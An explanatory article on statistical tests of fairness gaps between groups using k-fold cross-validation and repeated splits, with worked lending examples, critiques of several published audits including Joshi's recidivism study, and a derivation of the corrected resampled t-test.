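# Testing whether fairness gaps between groups are statistically significant with k-fold cross-validation

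## Fairness gaps, chance and cross-validation

A fairness gap is a difference between two groups of people in how often a classifier favours or misclassifies them. The classifiers discussed here sort people into two classes. For example, a lender's model predicts who will repay a loan, and a court's risk instrument predicts who will reoffend. To check whether such a model treats two groups alike, an evaluator computes the same rate for each group, such as the share of good borrowers the model approves, and subtracts one from the other. The difference is almost never exactly zero. A dataset contains a limited number of people, and a slightly different set of people would have given slightly different rates, and often a slightly different model. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether a gap of, say, eight percentage points is due to the model or to chance in who was included in the data.

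One way to test whether a fairness gap between two groups is statistically significant is to train and test the model many times on different divisions of the same data, collect each group's rate from every round, and run a significance test on the two sets of rates. Joshi (2025) proposes doing this with k-fold cross-validation in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*.

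*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), one of the founding papers on group fairness, sets aside finite-sample error on the grounds that, with reasonably balanced groups and outcomes, the few numbers needed to check its criteria "can be estimated to very high accuracy from samples". That is reasonable for a lender with millions of records, but much less so for a court with a few thousand defendants. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) argues that even if the true rates are identical across groups, the estimated rates will differ slightly because of measurement and sampling error, so demanding perfect equality would rule out algorithmic risk assessment altogether.

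### Four rates and the criteria that compare them

All the metrics here come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts people by their predicted and actual outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a person the model correctly classed as positive, and a false positive (FP) is one it wrongly classed as positive. True negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN) are people it classed as negative, correctly and wrongly respectively.

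Suppose a lender tests a finished model on 1,250 past applicants whose repayment records it knows, with "positive" meaning "repays". Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 repaid and 600 defaulted. The model approves 320 of those who repaid and 60 of those who defaulted. Group B has 250 applicants, of whom 100 repaid and 150 defaulted. The model approves 72 of those who repaid and 18 of those who defaulted.

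| Metric | Computed as | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) | Criterion that requires a zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 | Statistical parity |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | Predictive equality |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 | Predictive parity |

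Authors do not always use the same names for these criteria. Hardt and colleagues call statistical parity "demographic parity". They coined "equal opportunity" for equal true positive rates and "equalized odds" for the stricter requirement that both true and false positive rates match. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses "predictive equality" for equal false positive rates. This term is easy to confuse with predictive parity, which concerns the people whom the model has classed as positive. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still defines statistical parity, equality of opportunity and predictive parity in the same way. The meaning of "positive" also varies between studies. For a lender it is the good outcome, but in recidivism work it is often the prediction that a person will reoffend, in which case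 a high selection rate is bad for the group.

Some gaps follow from arithmetic whatever the sample size. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that, within any group, the rates obey

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR,

where b is the base rate, the share of the group that is actually positive. In the data she studied, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Give both groups a positive predictive value of 0.65 and a true positive rate of 0.70, and the formula yields false positive rates of about 0.39 and 0.24. More data would not close that gap. A significance test can help to tell a real gap from a chance one, but it cannot say where a real gap comes from or whether it is unjust.

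### Could the gap be chance?

Sampling error is the difference between a model's rate in the data and its rate over the whole population. Nobody can observe it directly, but its typical size can be calculated, usually as the standard error. Wang's *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* describes the standard error as how much an estimate would vary if the same audit were repeated on new samples.

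A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two groups have the same true rate. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the data, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) stress in the American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, evaluators report a difference as significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the test's assumptions hold, its false positive rate (how often it reports a difference when there is none) is about 5%. This is different from the classifier's false positive rate in the table above.

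For a gap between two rates the standard tool is the two-proportion z-test. Take the true positive rates of the lender's model, 320 of 400 against 72 of 100. Under the null hypothesis both groups share one true rate, so, as Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)* explains, the best estimate of it pools them: 392 of 500, or 0.784. The standard error of the gap is then

√[0.784 × 0.216 × (1/400 + 1/100)] ≈ 0.046.

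Group B, with a quarter as many positives, contributes four fifths of the variance under that square root. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 0.08 / 0.046 ≈ 1.74. A standard normal variable falls at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 8% of the time, so p ≈ 0.08 and the eight-point gap is compatible with chance.

The result is also compatible with a serious disparity. A confidence interval need not assume equal rates, and Wang's formula keeps the two groups' variances separate. The standard error becomes 0.049, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.18. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a fairly large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, so p = 0.08 is not proof of fairness. With twice as many people in every cell and the same rates, p would be about 0.01.

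Published audits use the test in this form. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) applies it to pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars, for example to compare the shares of men and women that a detector misses. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how a company checked its own software. It uses the z-test on each group's error rate only as a first screen, because a p-value does not show whether a difference matters in practice, and the test can miss an important difference when a subgroup is small.

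The test's normal approximation also requires enough people. According to a statistics textbook from Macmillan, each sample should have at least five successes and five failures. The lender's data easily meet this requirement, with 28 failures in the smaller group.

### k-fold cross-validation and repeated splits

The lender in the example had a finished model and new people to test it on. Often the same dataset has to be used for both training and testing, and a model tested on the people it learned from will look better than it is. The simplest remedy is a single split, which sets aside part of the data for testing. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) list the weaknesses of this approach in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*: the result can depend heavily on an arbitrary division, the test set may be small, and an analyst may be tempted to report whichever split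 gave a good result.

k-fold cross-validation uses everyone for testing exactly once. With k = 10 and the lender's 1,250 applicants, it goes as follows.

1. Divide the applicants at random into ten folds of 125.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a model on the other 1,125 applicants.
3. Apply that model to the first fold and compute each group's metric there.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds as the test set, training a new model every time.

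This produces ten true positive rates for group A, ten for group B, and ten gaps between them, one per fold. It also produces one out-of-fold prediction for each applicant, made by the model that did not train on that person. The usual next step is to average over the folds. Joshi instead proposes treating each group's per-fold values as a distribution and comparing the two distributions.

Group B has 100 actual positives, so each fold holds about ten, and one applicant changes the group's true positive rate in a fold by about 0.1, which is more than the whole gap at issue. Group A has about 40 positives per fold, so its rate moves in steps of 0.025. A typical run might give group B rates of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.72. Even if all ten models were identical, sampling error alone would give these rates a standard deviation of about 0.14. A z-test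 inside one fold would also break the textbook rule, since ten positives at a rate of 0.72 leave only about three failures.

Repeated splits drop the requirement that each person be tested exactly once. The evaluator draws a random test set of, for example, 20% of the applicants, trains on the remaining 80%, and records each group's metric, then repeats the process with a new draw from all the applicants. A hundred rounds give a hundred values per group. Each test set now holds about 20 of group B's positives, so the steps in the group's metric shrink to 0.05. But the test sets overlap. The average applicant appears in 20 of the hundred, and any two test sets share about a fifth of their applicants. Running a thousand rounds instead of a hundred gives ten times as many values but adds no new applicants.

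Neither list consists of independent observations, because the training sets overlap and the data from people used to test one model is also used to train the others (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020, *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*).

### Whose gap is it?

When cross-validation has trained ten or a hundred models, a test for a fairness gap must specify which gap it is about. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a method is meant to estimate its estimand, and here there are three candidates. Let Δ(f) be the gap that a particular model f would show over the whole population, with no sampling error.

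The gap of one fixed model is Δ(f), where f is the model in use. This is the relevant gap for an auditor of a deployed system or an applicant the system turned down, because neither is concerned with what the lender's software would have produced from other training data. The z-test on a new sample of people addresses this estimand directly, since the model stays the same and only the sample varies.

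The average gap of the training procedure is the mean of Δ(f) over all the models that the procedure would produce from fresh datasets of the same size. This matters to a researcher who compares methods, for example to learn whether a fairness-aware algorithm yields smaller gaps than an ordinary one. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, make the same distinction for prediction error, between a practitioner who cares about the specific model being deployed and a researcher who compares fitting algorithms and cares about the average.

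The average gap of the k fitted models, [Δ(f₁) + … + Δ(fₖ)] / k, lies between them. It describes the ten models that cross-validation trained, and it would change with another dataset or another division into folds. Bayle and colleagues define its counterpart for prediction error, the "k-fold test error". Hardly anyone deploys those ten models, and Bates and colleagues remark that the quantity is of interest because of its technical properties. It is the one for which Bayle and colleagues could prove that cross-validation gives valid large-sample intervals under mild conditions, so it matters mostly to people who need a test with a guarantee.

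The three can disagree. Suppose that, depending on the training data, a procedure produces a model with a gap of 0.05 against group B half the time and a model with the same gap against group A the other half. Its average gap is zero, so a researcher would be right to report no systematic bias. An auditor could still rightly object to whichever model the lender installed, because every model the procedure produces is biased.

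Cross-validation tends to estimate the average performance of the training procedure rather than the performance of the final model. Bates and colleagues proved that, for linear regression by ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the full data, given the input features. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals, which are independent of the fitted coefficients that determine the true error. In a simulation with 100 observations and 20 features, the estimate's correlation with the final model's true error was below 1%, compared with 8.5% for the average error of the k fitted models. Their proof concerns squared error, so it suggests but does not prove that gaps in true positive rates have the same problem. They also show that, with a fixed number of features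 and a growing sample, the differences between the estimands become negligible relative to the variance of the estimate, so the distinction matters most when there are few data or many features.

Each of the ten models trained on 1,125 of the 1,250 applicants, so *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) takes the estimand to be the procedure's average performance at the smaller training size. The difference from performance at the full size is usually slight with ten folds, but may not be with repeated splits that train on only half the data.

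Cross-validation can still help an auditor who has few test cases. Pan and colleagues estimated the error of one specific model and found that, when its own test set was small, the average over many random splits was closer to the true error than the model's own test result. With a large test set and a small training set, the model's own test result was closer. Their method combines the two estimates. On 300 hourly records of bicycle rentals, split into 80 for training and 220 for testing, the combined estimate differed from the model's true squared error of about 17,700 by 1,925 on average, compared with 2,050 for the single split and 2,040 for cross-validation.

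## Applied studies: fairness tests run on cross-validation folds

Cross-validation produces a list of fold-level values for each of two groups, and a t-test is the standard way to check whether the averages of two lists differ. Uddin, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied it to fairness in *A Novel Approach for Assessing Fairness in Deployed Machine Learning Algorithms*. Joshi proposed much the same framework a year later without citing them, and wrote that the existing literature offered no way to tell a significant disparity from a chance one. Joshi trains one model for everybody, while Uddin and colleagues train a separate model for each group, so a gap in their study is a difference between models rather than between one model's results for two groups.

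### The procedure

The test is mechanical once the evaluator has picked a metric, two groups and a number of folds, and decided whether a gap in either direction counts or only one that harms a particular group.

1. Run k-fold cross-validation with one model per fold, trained on members of both groups together.
2. List the metric's fold-level values, a₁ … aₖ for group A and b₁ … bₖ for group B.
3. Compute the means ā and b̄ and the standard deviations s_A and s_B of the two lists, and from them t = (ā − b̄) / √(s_A²/k + s_B²/k).
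4. Find the p-value of t and report a significant gap if it is below 0.05.

The formula in step 3 is Welch's t-test, which allows the two lists to have different spreads. The p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how precisely the data estimate the spread and here lie between k − 1 and 2(k − 1). *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same test on five folds, but to compare two models rather than two groups. Because a₁ and b₁ come from the same model, an evaluator can also pair them, take the gap in each fold, and divide the average gap by s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the gaps.

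In the lender's data, group B's true positive rates in the ten folds averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Suppose group A's rates in the same folds were 0.8, 0.85, 0.75, 0.8, 0.9, 0.775, 0.725, 0.825, 0.8 and 0.775, which average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An unpaired t-test then gives t = 0.08 / 0.039 ≈ 2.0 on about 12 degrees of freedom, and a paired test gives t ≈ 2.2 on 9 degrees of freedom. Both give p ≈ 0.06. The two-proportion test on the same 500 good borrowers gave p ≈ 0.08. The three p-values are close because the ten folds are just those 500 people divided into groups.

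However, the formula for t uses the number of folds as the sample size, rather than the number of people. This matters little when the folds are separate, because dividing the data into more folds makes each one smaller and its rates noisier. But with repeated splits, the evaluator can add as many rounds as they like without shrinking the test sets, so t grows with the number of rounds.

### One model for both groups, or one model per group

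Uddin and colleagues ran their version with k set to 20 or 10, on five datasets and with six standard algorithms. They found that the same dataset could be judged fair with one algorithm and unfair with another. They depart from step 1 by dividing the data by group first, then training and cross-validating a separate model within each group. They then compare the two lists of results.

Training separate models for each group tests how learnable each group is. With the lender's data, group A's models would train on 900 people at a time and group B's on 225. Group B's models would probably be worse for that reason alone, and the gap could be significant in the t-test even though no model had treated the two groups differently. Noisier repayment records in group B would have the same effect.

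The test can also miss a gap that matters. Suppose that frequent changes of address predict default in group A but not in group B, whose members move often for work. A shared model learns mostly from group A, which supplies four fifths of the applicants, so it will reject many good borrowers in group B. A model trained only on group B will approve them because it learns that moving doesn't predict default. Models trained separately on each group may then have equal true positive rates, and the algorithm will pass the test even though the shared model the lender uses is unfair.

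Training a separate model for each group can help diagnose poor performance. If predictions for group B are poor even with its own model, the likely causes are too few records or uninformative ones. If they are poor only with the shared model, the problem comes from pooling the groups. But the paper's title refers to deployed algorithms, and a deployed system normally applies one model to everyone. To test such a system, the two lists have to come from the same models.

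Uddin and colleagues also report a puzzling result for equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. For a support vector machine (an algorithm that separates two classes with the widest possible margin) on cardiovascular data, their table shows a significant difference in true positive rates but still lists equalized odds as satisfied. This is consistent with a rule that fails a model only if both rates differ. But equalized odds requires both rates to be equal, so a clear difference in either one violates it. Under such a rule, a model with very unequal true positive rates and equal false positive rates would pass about 95% of the time.

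Joshi handles the same criterion, equalized odds, correctly. Joshi tests each of the two rates at a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.025, which keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at or below 5%, and counts a rejection on either rate as a violation. The same results could therefore satisfy equalized odds in one study and violate it in the other.

### Joshi's tests of recidivism forecasts

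Joshi's data come from a forecasting contest that the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held in 2021. The Institute's *Putting the results into context* describes the rules and the data. The records cover people whom Georgia released from prison to parole supervision between 2013 and 2015, and the outcome is an arrest for a new crime within three years. Joshi sometimes writes of people who return to prison, but the data record arrests. The Institute removed the small numbers of people of other races to protect their identities, so everyone in the data is Black or white. For its fairness prizes, it penalised each entry by the gap in false positive rates between the races without testing whether the gap was significant, so a gap that arose by chance lowered an entry's score as much as a real gap of the same size.

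Joshi trained four kinds of model: logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which use a weighted sum of the predictors, and random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. Joshi described the cross-validation as having 250 folds. Joshi coded no new arrest as "positive", so a false negative is a person wrongly forecast to reoffend. The Institute used the opposite coding, so its false positive rate covers the people Joshi counted as false negatives.

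The gradient boosting models predicted no new arrest more often for white people than for Black people. This gap in selection rates was 0.047, with a t statistic of 83.9. The gap in overall accuracy was only 0.007, but its t statistic was 14.2. Joshi ran the same kind of test for equal opportunity, predictive parity and several other definitions of fairness. Three of them appear below, with the t statistic in brackets. Treatment equality compares the two groups' ratios of false negatives to false positives. The balance criteria compare the groups' average probability scores among people who had the same outcome.

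| Definition | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant analysis | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment equality | −0.139 (5.5) | 0.296 (−21.9) | 0.579 (−40.8) | 0.187 (−17.7) |
| Balance, no new arrest | 0.021 (−52.1) | 0.042 (−101.0) | 0.043 (−121.7) | 0.038 (−78.9) |
| Balance, new arrest | 0.123 (−354.3) | 0.259 (−686.1) | 0.218 (−686.4) | 0.321 (−732.1) |

These t-tests are one-tailed and test only for harm to Black people. Logistic regression's gap in treatment equality has the opposite sign to the other models' gaps, so its p-value is 1, and Joshi lists it as the only model that does not violate the criterion. In a two-tailed test, its t statistic of 5.5 would be highly significant. A one-tailed test suits an auditor who must answer a specific complaint of discrimination against one group, but treatment equality requires the groups to have equal ratios,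 and by Joshi's numbers they do not under logistic regression.

Other tests in the paper use people instead of folds as the unit of analysis. Joshi collects an out-of-fold prediction for every person and checks calibration, which here means that Black and white people with the same score should have the same chance of a new arrest. The test sorts scores into ten bins and compares the groups' outcomes with a chi-squared statistic. Logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis and random forests fail, with statistics between 45 and 62. Gradient boosting passes, with a statistic of 15.1 (p = 0.089). The same model has a t statistic of 732 in the table above. Different criteria can give different answers, but the change of unit from people to folds should already make a reader suspicious of the larger statistic.

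Joshi then changes only each person's recorded race and counts the predictions that flip. With linear discriminant analysis, 265 white people would have received a better forecast if recorded as Black, and 354 Black people would have received a worse one if recorded as white. No predictions flipped the other way. Gradient boosting shows a weaker version of the same pattern, and with random forests the flips in each direction are about balanced. Joshi concludes that linear discriminant analysis and gradient boosting may produce "reverse discrimination", although he had found both biased against Black people under several other definitions of fairness.

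A final test pairs each person with the most similar person of the other race and compares their forecasts. Joshi reports that all four models favour the white member of the pair, but the counts for logistic regression do not support this. Among Black people whose forecast differed from their nearest white neighbour's, 3,175 had the better forecast and 2,727 the worse one. Among white people whose forecast differed from their nearest Black neighbour's, 2,403 had the better forecast and 2,167 the worse one. Because each group did better when the matching started from its own members, the significant p-values for this model do not show a bias against either group.

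Gradient boosting is biased against Black people according to its selection rates and the balance criteria, unbiased according to calibration, and biased in favour of Black people when only race is changed. Joshi recommends that the field settle on stricter definitions so that results stop depending on which one is chosen. Better tests would not remove this conflict, because the definitions measure different things, and Chouldechova's formula shows that some of them cannot all hold when base rates differ. But some of the individual results also depend on t statistics that look far too large.

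### Rechecking Joshi's figures

Joshi says the dataset has 250,000 records, which is about ten times too many. The Office of Justice Programs' *NIJ's Recidivism Challenge Full Dataset* (2021) describes "roughly 26,000 individuals". Mohler (2024), in *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset*, gives 25,835. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022) lists 18,028 people in the contest's training set and 7,807 in its test set, which add up to the same total. Joshi's tables of flipped predictions contain 10,949 white and 14,801 Black people, or 25,750 in all.

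Those tables also show how many people of each race received a favourable forecast, which is enough for a two-proportion test of the selection rates. The results below were calculated from Joshi's counts and do not appear in Joshi's paper.

| Model | White people forecast no new arrest | Black people forecast no new arrest | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27.8% | 26.9% | 0.009 | 1.6 |
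| Linear discriminant analysis | 38.9% | 34.0% | 0.049 | 8.1 |
| Random forest | 37.2% | 31.0% | 0.063 | 10.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 40.7% | 36.0% | 0.047 | 7.7 |

The gap for gradient boosting matches the one Joshi reports, so the counts and the t-test evidently describe the same predictions. The z of 7.7 is very strong evidence of a difference in selection rates, though it is far below 83.9. The evidence is just as strong for random forests and linear discriminant analysis. The gap for logistic regression is compatible with chance (two-tailed p ≈ 0.11).

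The evidence for the accuracy gaps is weaker. Gradient boosting's gap of 0.007 has a z of about 1.3, whereas Joshi reports t = 14.2. Logistic regression's gap of 0.009 has a z of about 1.5. Neither is significant, even in a one-tailed test. These recalculations treat the out-of-fold predictions as if a single model had made them all. That is a mild assumption with 250 folds, because the models each train on 99.6% of the data and should differ little.

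The reported t statistics are large because the standard errors are small. Since t is the gap divided by its standard error, a gap of 0.047 and a t of 83.9 imply a standard error of about 0.00056. Multiplying that by √250 gives the spread between folds that must have been used in the formula, √(s_A² + s_B²) ≈ 0.009.

The selection rates could not have been that steady across 250 separate folds. A fold of 103 people contains about 44 white and 59 Black people. Sampling error alone would give the selection rates a standard deviation across folds of 0.074 for white people and 0.062 for Black people. The combined standard deviation would be 0.097, eleven times what the reported t implies. Using 0.097 in the formula gives t ≈ 7.6, nearly the same as the two-proportion test.

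The mistaken record count does not explain the discrepancy. With 250,000 people, each fold would hold 1,000, the combined spread would be 0.031, and t would be about 24. The results for the balance criteria are even harder to explain. For gradient boosting to reach a t of 732 among people with a new arrest, their individual scores would need a standard deviation of less than 0.03 within each race, so nearly all rearrested people of the same race would have almost the same score. Such a model could hardly have filled the ten score bins of the calibration test. The gap itself, 0.321, is also hard to reconcile with selection rates that differ by only 0.047.

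Overlapping test sets would account for much of this. The 250 rounds may have been repeated splits, each testing on a random 30% of the people, the share the Institute held out for its contest. If so, and if the models barely varied, the fold-level selection rates for gradient boosting would produce a t of about 79, and the accuracies one of about 13. Joshi reports 83.9 and 14.2, which are close. But Joshi describes no such splits, so the overlap is an inference from the size of the numbers.

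However, splitting the full dataset of 25,835 people into 250 equal folds puts 103 people in each and leaves 85 over, and Joshi's tables cover 25,750 people, exactly 250 times 103. The out-of-fold predictions therefore probably came from 250 separate folds with the remainder discarded, and the t-tests may have used values from some other set of splits. Checking Joshi's code would resolve this. Whatever the explanation, the t-tests imply far more precision than 25,750 people can supply. The large selection gaps are still statistically significant in an ordinary test, but the accuracy gaps and logistic regression's selection gap are not.

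### Fold and seed tests in other recent studies

Medical researchers have begun to run similar tests, and some of their p-values have the same problem. In *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, Conahan, Robinson and colleagues (2025) built models to decide which smokers should have lung cancer screening. They wanted Black and white smokers who go on to develop lung cancer to have the same chance of being eligible, a criterion called equal opportunity. They trained the models on 33,403 people from one arm of a large American trial, tested them on 34,209 from the other, and ran a paired t-test on the average gap in true positive rates.

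Under the official 2021 screening criteria, the gap was 0.067 (p < 0.001). The researchers' adjusted logistic regression reduced it to 0.0081, still significant at p < 0.001. Their preferred model had a gap of 0.0034 (p = 0.07), and they called it unbiased.

These p-values are hard to believe because so few Black patients developed lung cancer. Black participants were 5.74% of the training data, and 4.44% of them developed lung cancer, which comes to about 85 people. If the test data had a similar mix, the Black true positive rate was calculated from about 90 patients who developed lung cancer, and one more eligible patient among them would have raised it by about 0.011. The gap reported as significant, 0.0081, is smaller than that. By a two-proportion calculation, it is about a fifth of a standard error, and even the gap of 0.067 under the official criteria is only about 1.5 standard errors.

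A paired t-test needs many pairs of rates, and such a small p-value for such a small gap suggests that the pairs came from repeatedly resampling the same patients. Conahan and colleagues give a much more informative 95% interval for their preferred model's gap in training, from −0.096 to 0.06. The difference between 0.0081 and 0.0034 is almost no evidence about which model is fairer.

With few folds, the test can be too cautious. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 artificial patients and trained models to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days. They built a gender effect into the data, so that men were less likely to be readmitted than equally sick women. For logistic regression, the gap in true positive rates averaged 0.226 over five folds, with a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.419. If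 that is the usual t interval, the gap's standard deviation across folds was about 0.16, and a t-test would give p ≈ 0.03.

Alu and colleagues based their verdict on a permutation test instead, which shuffles the group labels many times to measure how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the real one. The gap was 0.256 for logistic regression (p = 0.008) and 0.055 for a random forest (p = 0.57), which they take as a sign that the audit separates systematic discrimination from random variation. But both models learned from the same data, with the same built-in gender effect. The forest may have picked up less of that effect, or the test may have missed a real gap of moderate size, and a p-value of 0.57 doesn't show which explanation is right.

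Some studies vary only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* compares accuracy on female and male patients over five seeds. Accuracy was 3.93 percentage points higher for female patients, and a paired t-test gave p = 0.0019. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the size ranks and directions of the five gaps, gave p = 0.0625. This is the lowest exact two-sided p-value the test can give with five pairs, because the probability that all five gaps have the same direction is 2/32 under the null hypothesis. The t-test's small p-value therefore depends on the assumption that the gaps follow a normal distribution, which cannot be checked with five values. The researchers treated the tests as sensitivity analysis and did not claim to have established a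 sex disparity on a second dataset, where the t-test gave p = 0.015 before correction for multiple comparisons.

Researchers also use repeated splits to compare the fairness of whole systems. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a second model hides a first model's doubtful predictions from the human who works with it. The researchers randomly split the data into 75% for training and 25% for testing, retrained both models, and repeated this 30 times "to have enough samples for statistical testing". They then compared a fairness metric between versions of the system with a Mann-Whitney test, a rank-based test that does not require normally distributed values. The test assumes independent observations, but the 30 test sets overlap.

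## Theory: what the spread across folds can estimate

A t-test on fold-level values compares the average gap with the spread of the gaps across folds. That spread would show how far off the average could be if the folds were independent experiments, but they all come from one dataset. Anything that shifts all the gaps in the same direction moves the average without widening the spread.

### How correlation between folds misleads the t-test

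Let d₁, …, dₖ be the gaps in k folds. Suppose that each gap has variance σ² and that any two have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the average gap d̄ is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

Var(d̄) = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k.

The t-test estimates this quantity as s²/k, where s² is the sample variance, Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (k − 1). The sum of squared deviations has expectation k[σ² − Var(d̄)], which simplifies to (k − 1)σ²(1 − ρ). Therefore

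E(s²) = σ²(1 − ρ).

A positive correlation raises the true variance of the average and lowers the estimate of it. The true variance exceeds the expected estimate by a factor of [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ). With k = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 1.9/0.9, or 2.11, so the estimated standard error is too small by a factor of 1.45. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a t-test at the 5% level will then have a false positive rate of about 15%.

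Each gap can be written as dᵢ = μ + u + rᵢ, where μ is the gap the evaluator wants to know, u is an error common to all the folds, with variance ρσ², and rᵢ is an error specific to fold i, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common error u cancels out of every difference dᵢ − d̄, so it does not affect s², but it remains in full in the average d̄. A cross-validation run contains only one draw of u, which is not enough to estimate the variance of u.

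The lender's ten gaps average 0.08, with a sample variance of 0.0137. Very different values of ρ fit these two numbers equally well.

| Assumed ρ | Implied σ² | Standard error of the average gap | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0137 | 0.037 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.0152 | 0.054 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.0274 | 0.123 | 0.65 |

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* that a run has three unknowns (the true mean, the true variance and the correlation) but yields only a sample mean and a sample variance.

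### No unbiased estimator works for every distribution

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator of the variance of a k-fold cross-validation estimate is unbiased under all distributions of the data. This holds even if the estimator uses the individual results for all 1,250 people instead of the ten fold-level values.

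A short calculation shows the obstacle. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on person i, for example the squared error of the prediction, and divide n people into folds of m. Write v for the variance of one person's loss, c₁ for the covariance between two people in the same fold, whom the same model judges, and c₂ for the covariance between people in different folds, each of whom helps to train the other's model. The average loss then has variance

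(1/n)·v + [(m − 1)/n]·c₁ + [(n − m)/n]·c₂.

An analyst can try to estimate this from the data with a weighted sum of three averages: the average of the squares ℓᵢ², the average product of two losses from the same fold, and the average product of two losses from different folds. The expectation of each average is a variance or covariance plus μ², where μ is now the unknown true average loss. The μ² terms cancel only if the three weights add up to zero. But the weights that match the formula are 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to one, so no weighted sum can both match the formula and cancel the μ² terms.

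The theorem allows estimators that are correct under extra assumptions or become accurate as the dataset grows. Practical methods differ in which assumption they add.

### Deriving the corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, assumed a value for ρ. They considered J random splits, each with n_train people for training and n_test for testing, and took the correlation between the results of two splits to be the share of the data in the test set:

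ρ = n_test / (n_test + n_train).

The rest follows from the two formulas above. Since s² has expectation σ²(1 − ρ), the natural estimate of σ² is s²/(1 − ρ). Putting this into the variance of the mean, with J in place of k, gives

Var(d̄) ≈ s² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / [J(1 − ρ)] = s² · [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)].

With the assumed correlation, ρ/(1 − ρ) is n_test/n_train. The corrected resampled t-test therefore uses

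t = d̄ / [s·√(1/J + n_test/n_train)]

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The naive t-test has only 1/J under the square root.

As J grows, s approaches a fixed value, so the naive t grows like √J. The corrected t levels off at d̄ / [s·√(n_test/n_train)]. Suppose the lender uses repeated splits that test on 20% of the applicants, so each test set holds 80 of group A's good borrowers and 20 of group B's. If the model hardly changes between splits, the gaps in true positive rates have a standard deviation of about 0.098 around their average of 0.08. The two versions of t would then be roughly as follows.

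| Number of splits | Naive t | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 25.7 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 81.4 | 1.63 |

Repeating cross-validation enough times can make any nonzero gap significant under the naive test, which is how t statistics as large as Joshi's could arise from about 26,000 people.

For 10-fold cross-validation repeated 30 times, J is 300 and n_test/n_train is 1/9. The factor under the square root is 0.0033 in the naive test and 0.1144 in the corrected one, so the corrected standard error is about 5.9 times as large.

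The correction depends on the assumed correlation being accurate. Zeng and colleagues explain that the test finds too many false differences if the true correlation is higher than assumed, and loses power if it is lower. According to *Uncertainty Matters* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2024), the assumption is reasonable when the algorithm is not too flexible for the size of the training set, or when small changes in that set barely affect it.

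### What the correction recovers for a fixed model

The corrected t in the table approaches 1.63, the value that the two-proportion calculation gives when it keeps the two groups' variances separate (0.08 divided by 0.049). The match is exact for a model that does not change between splits. The following derivation is new, but it needs only standard sampling theory.

Fix the model and the dataset, and let σ_P² be the per-person variance, meaning the variance of the result for one person. For a true positive rate p, each actual positive contributes a 1 or a 0, and σ_P² is p(1 − p). Draw a test set that holds a fraction f of the n relevant people. The average over that test set varies around the average over all n people with variance

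(σ_P²/n) · (1 − f)/f.

The factor 1 − f appears because a test set that contains most of the dataset cannot differ much from the whole. Over many splits, s² estimates this variance. The correction multiplies it by n_test/n_train = f/(1 − f), which gives σ_P²/n, the square of the ordinary standard error from counting people. For a gap, the same calculation applies to each group and the two variances add.

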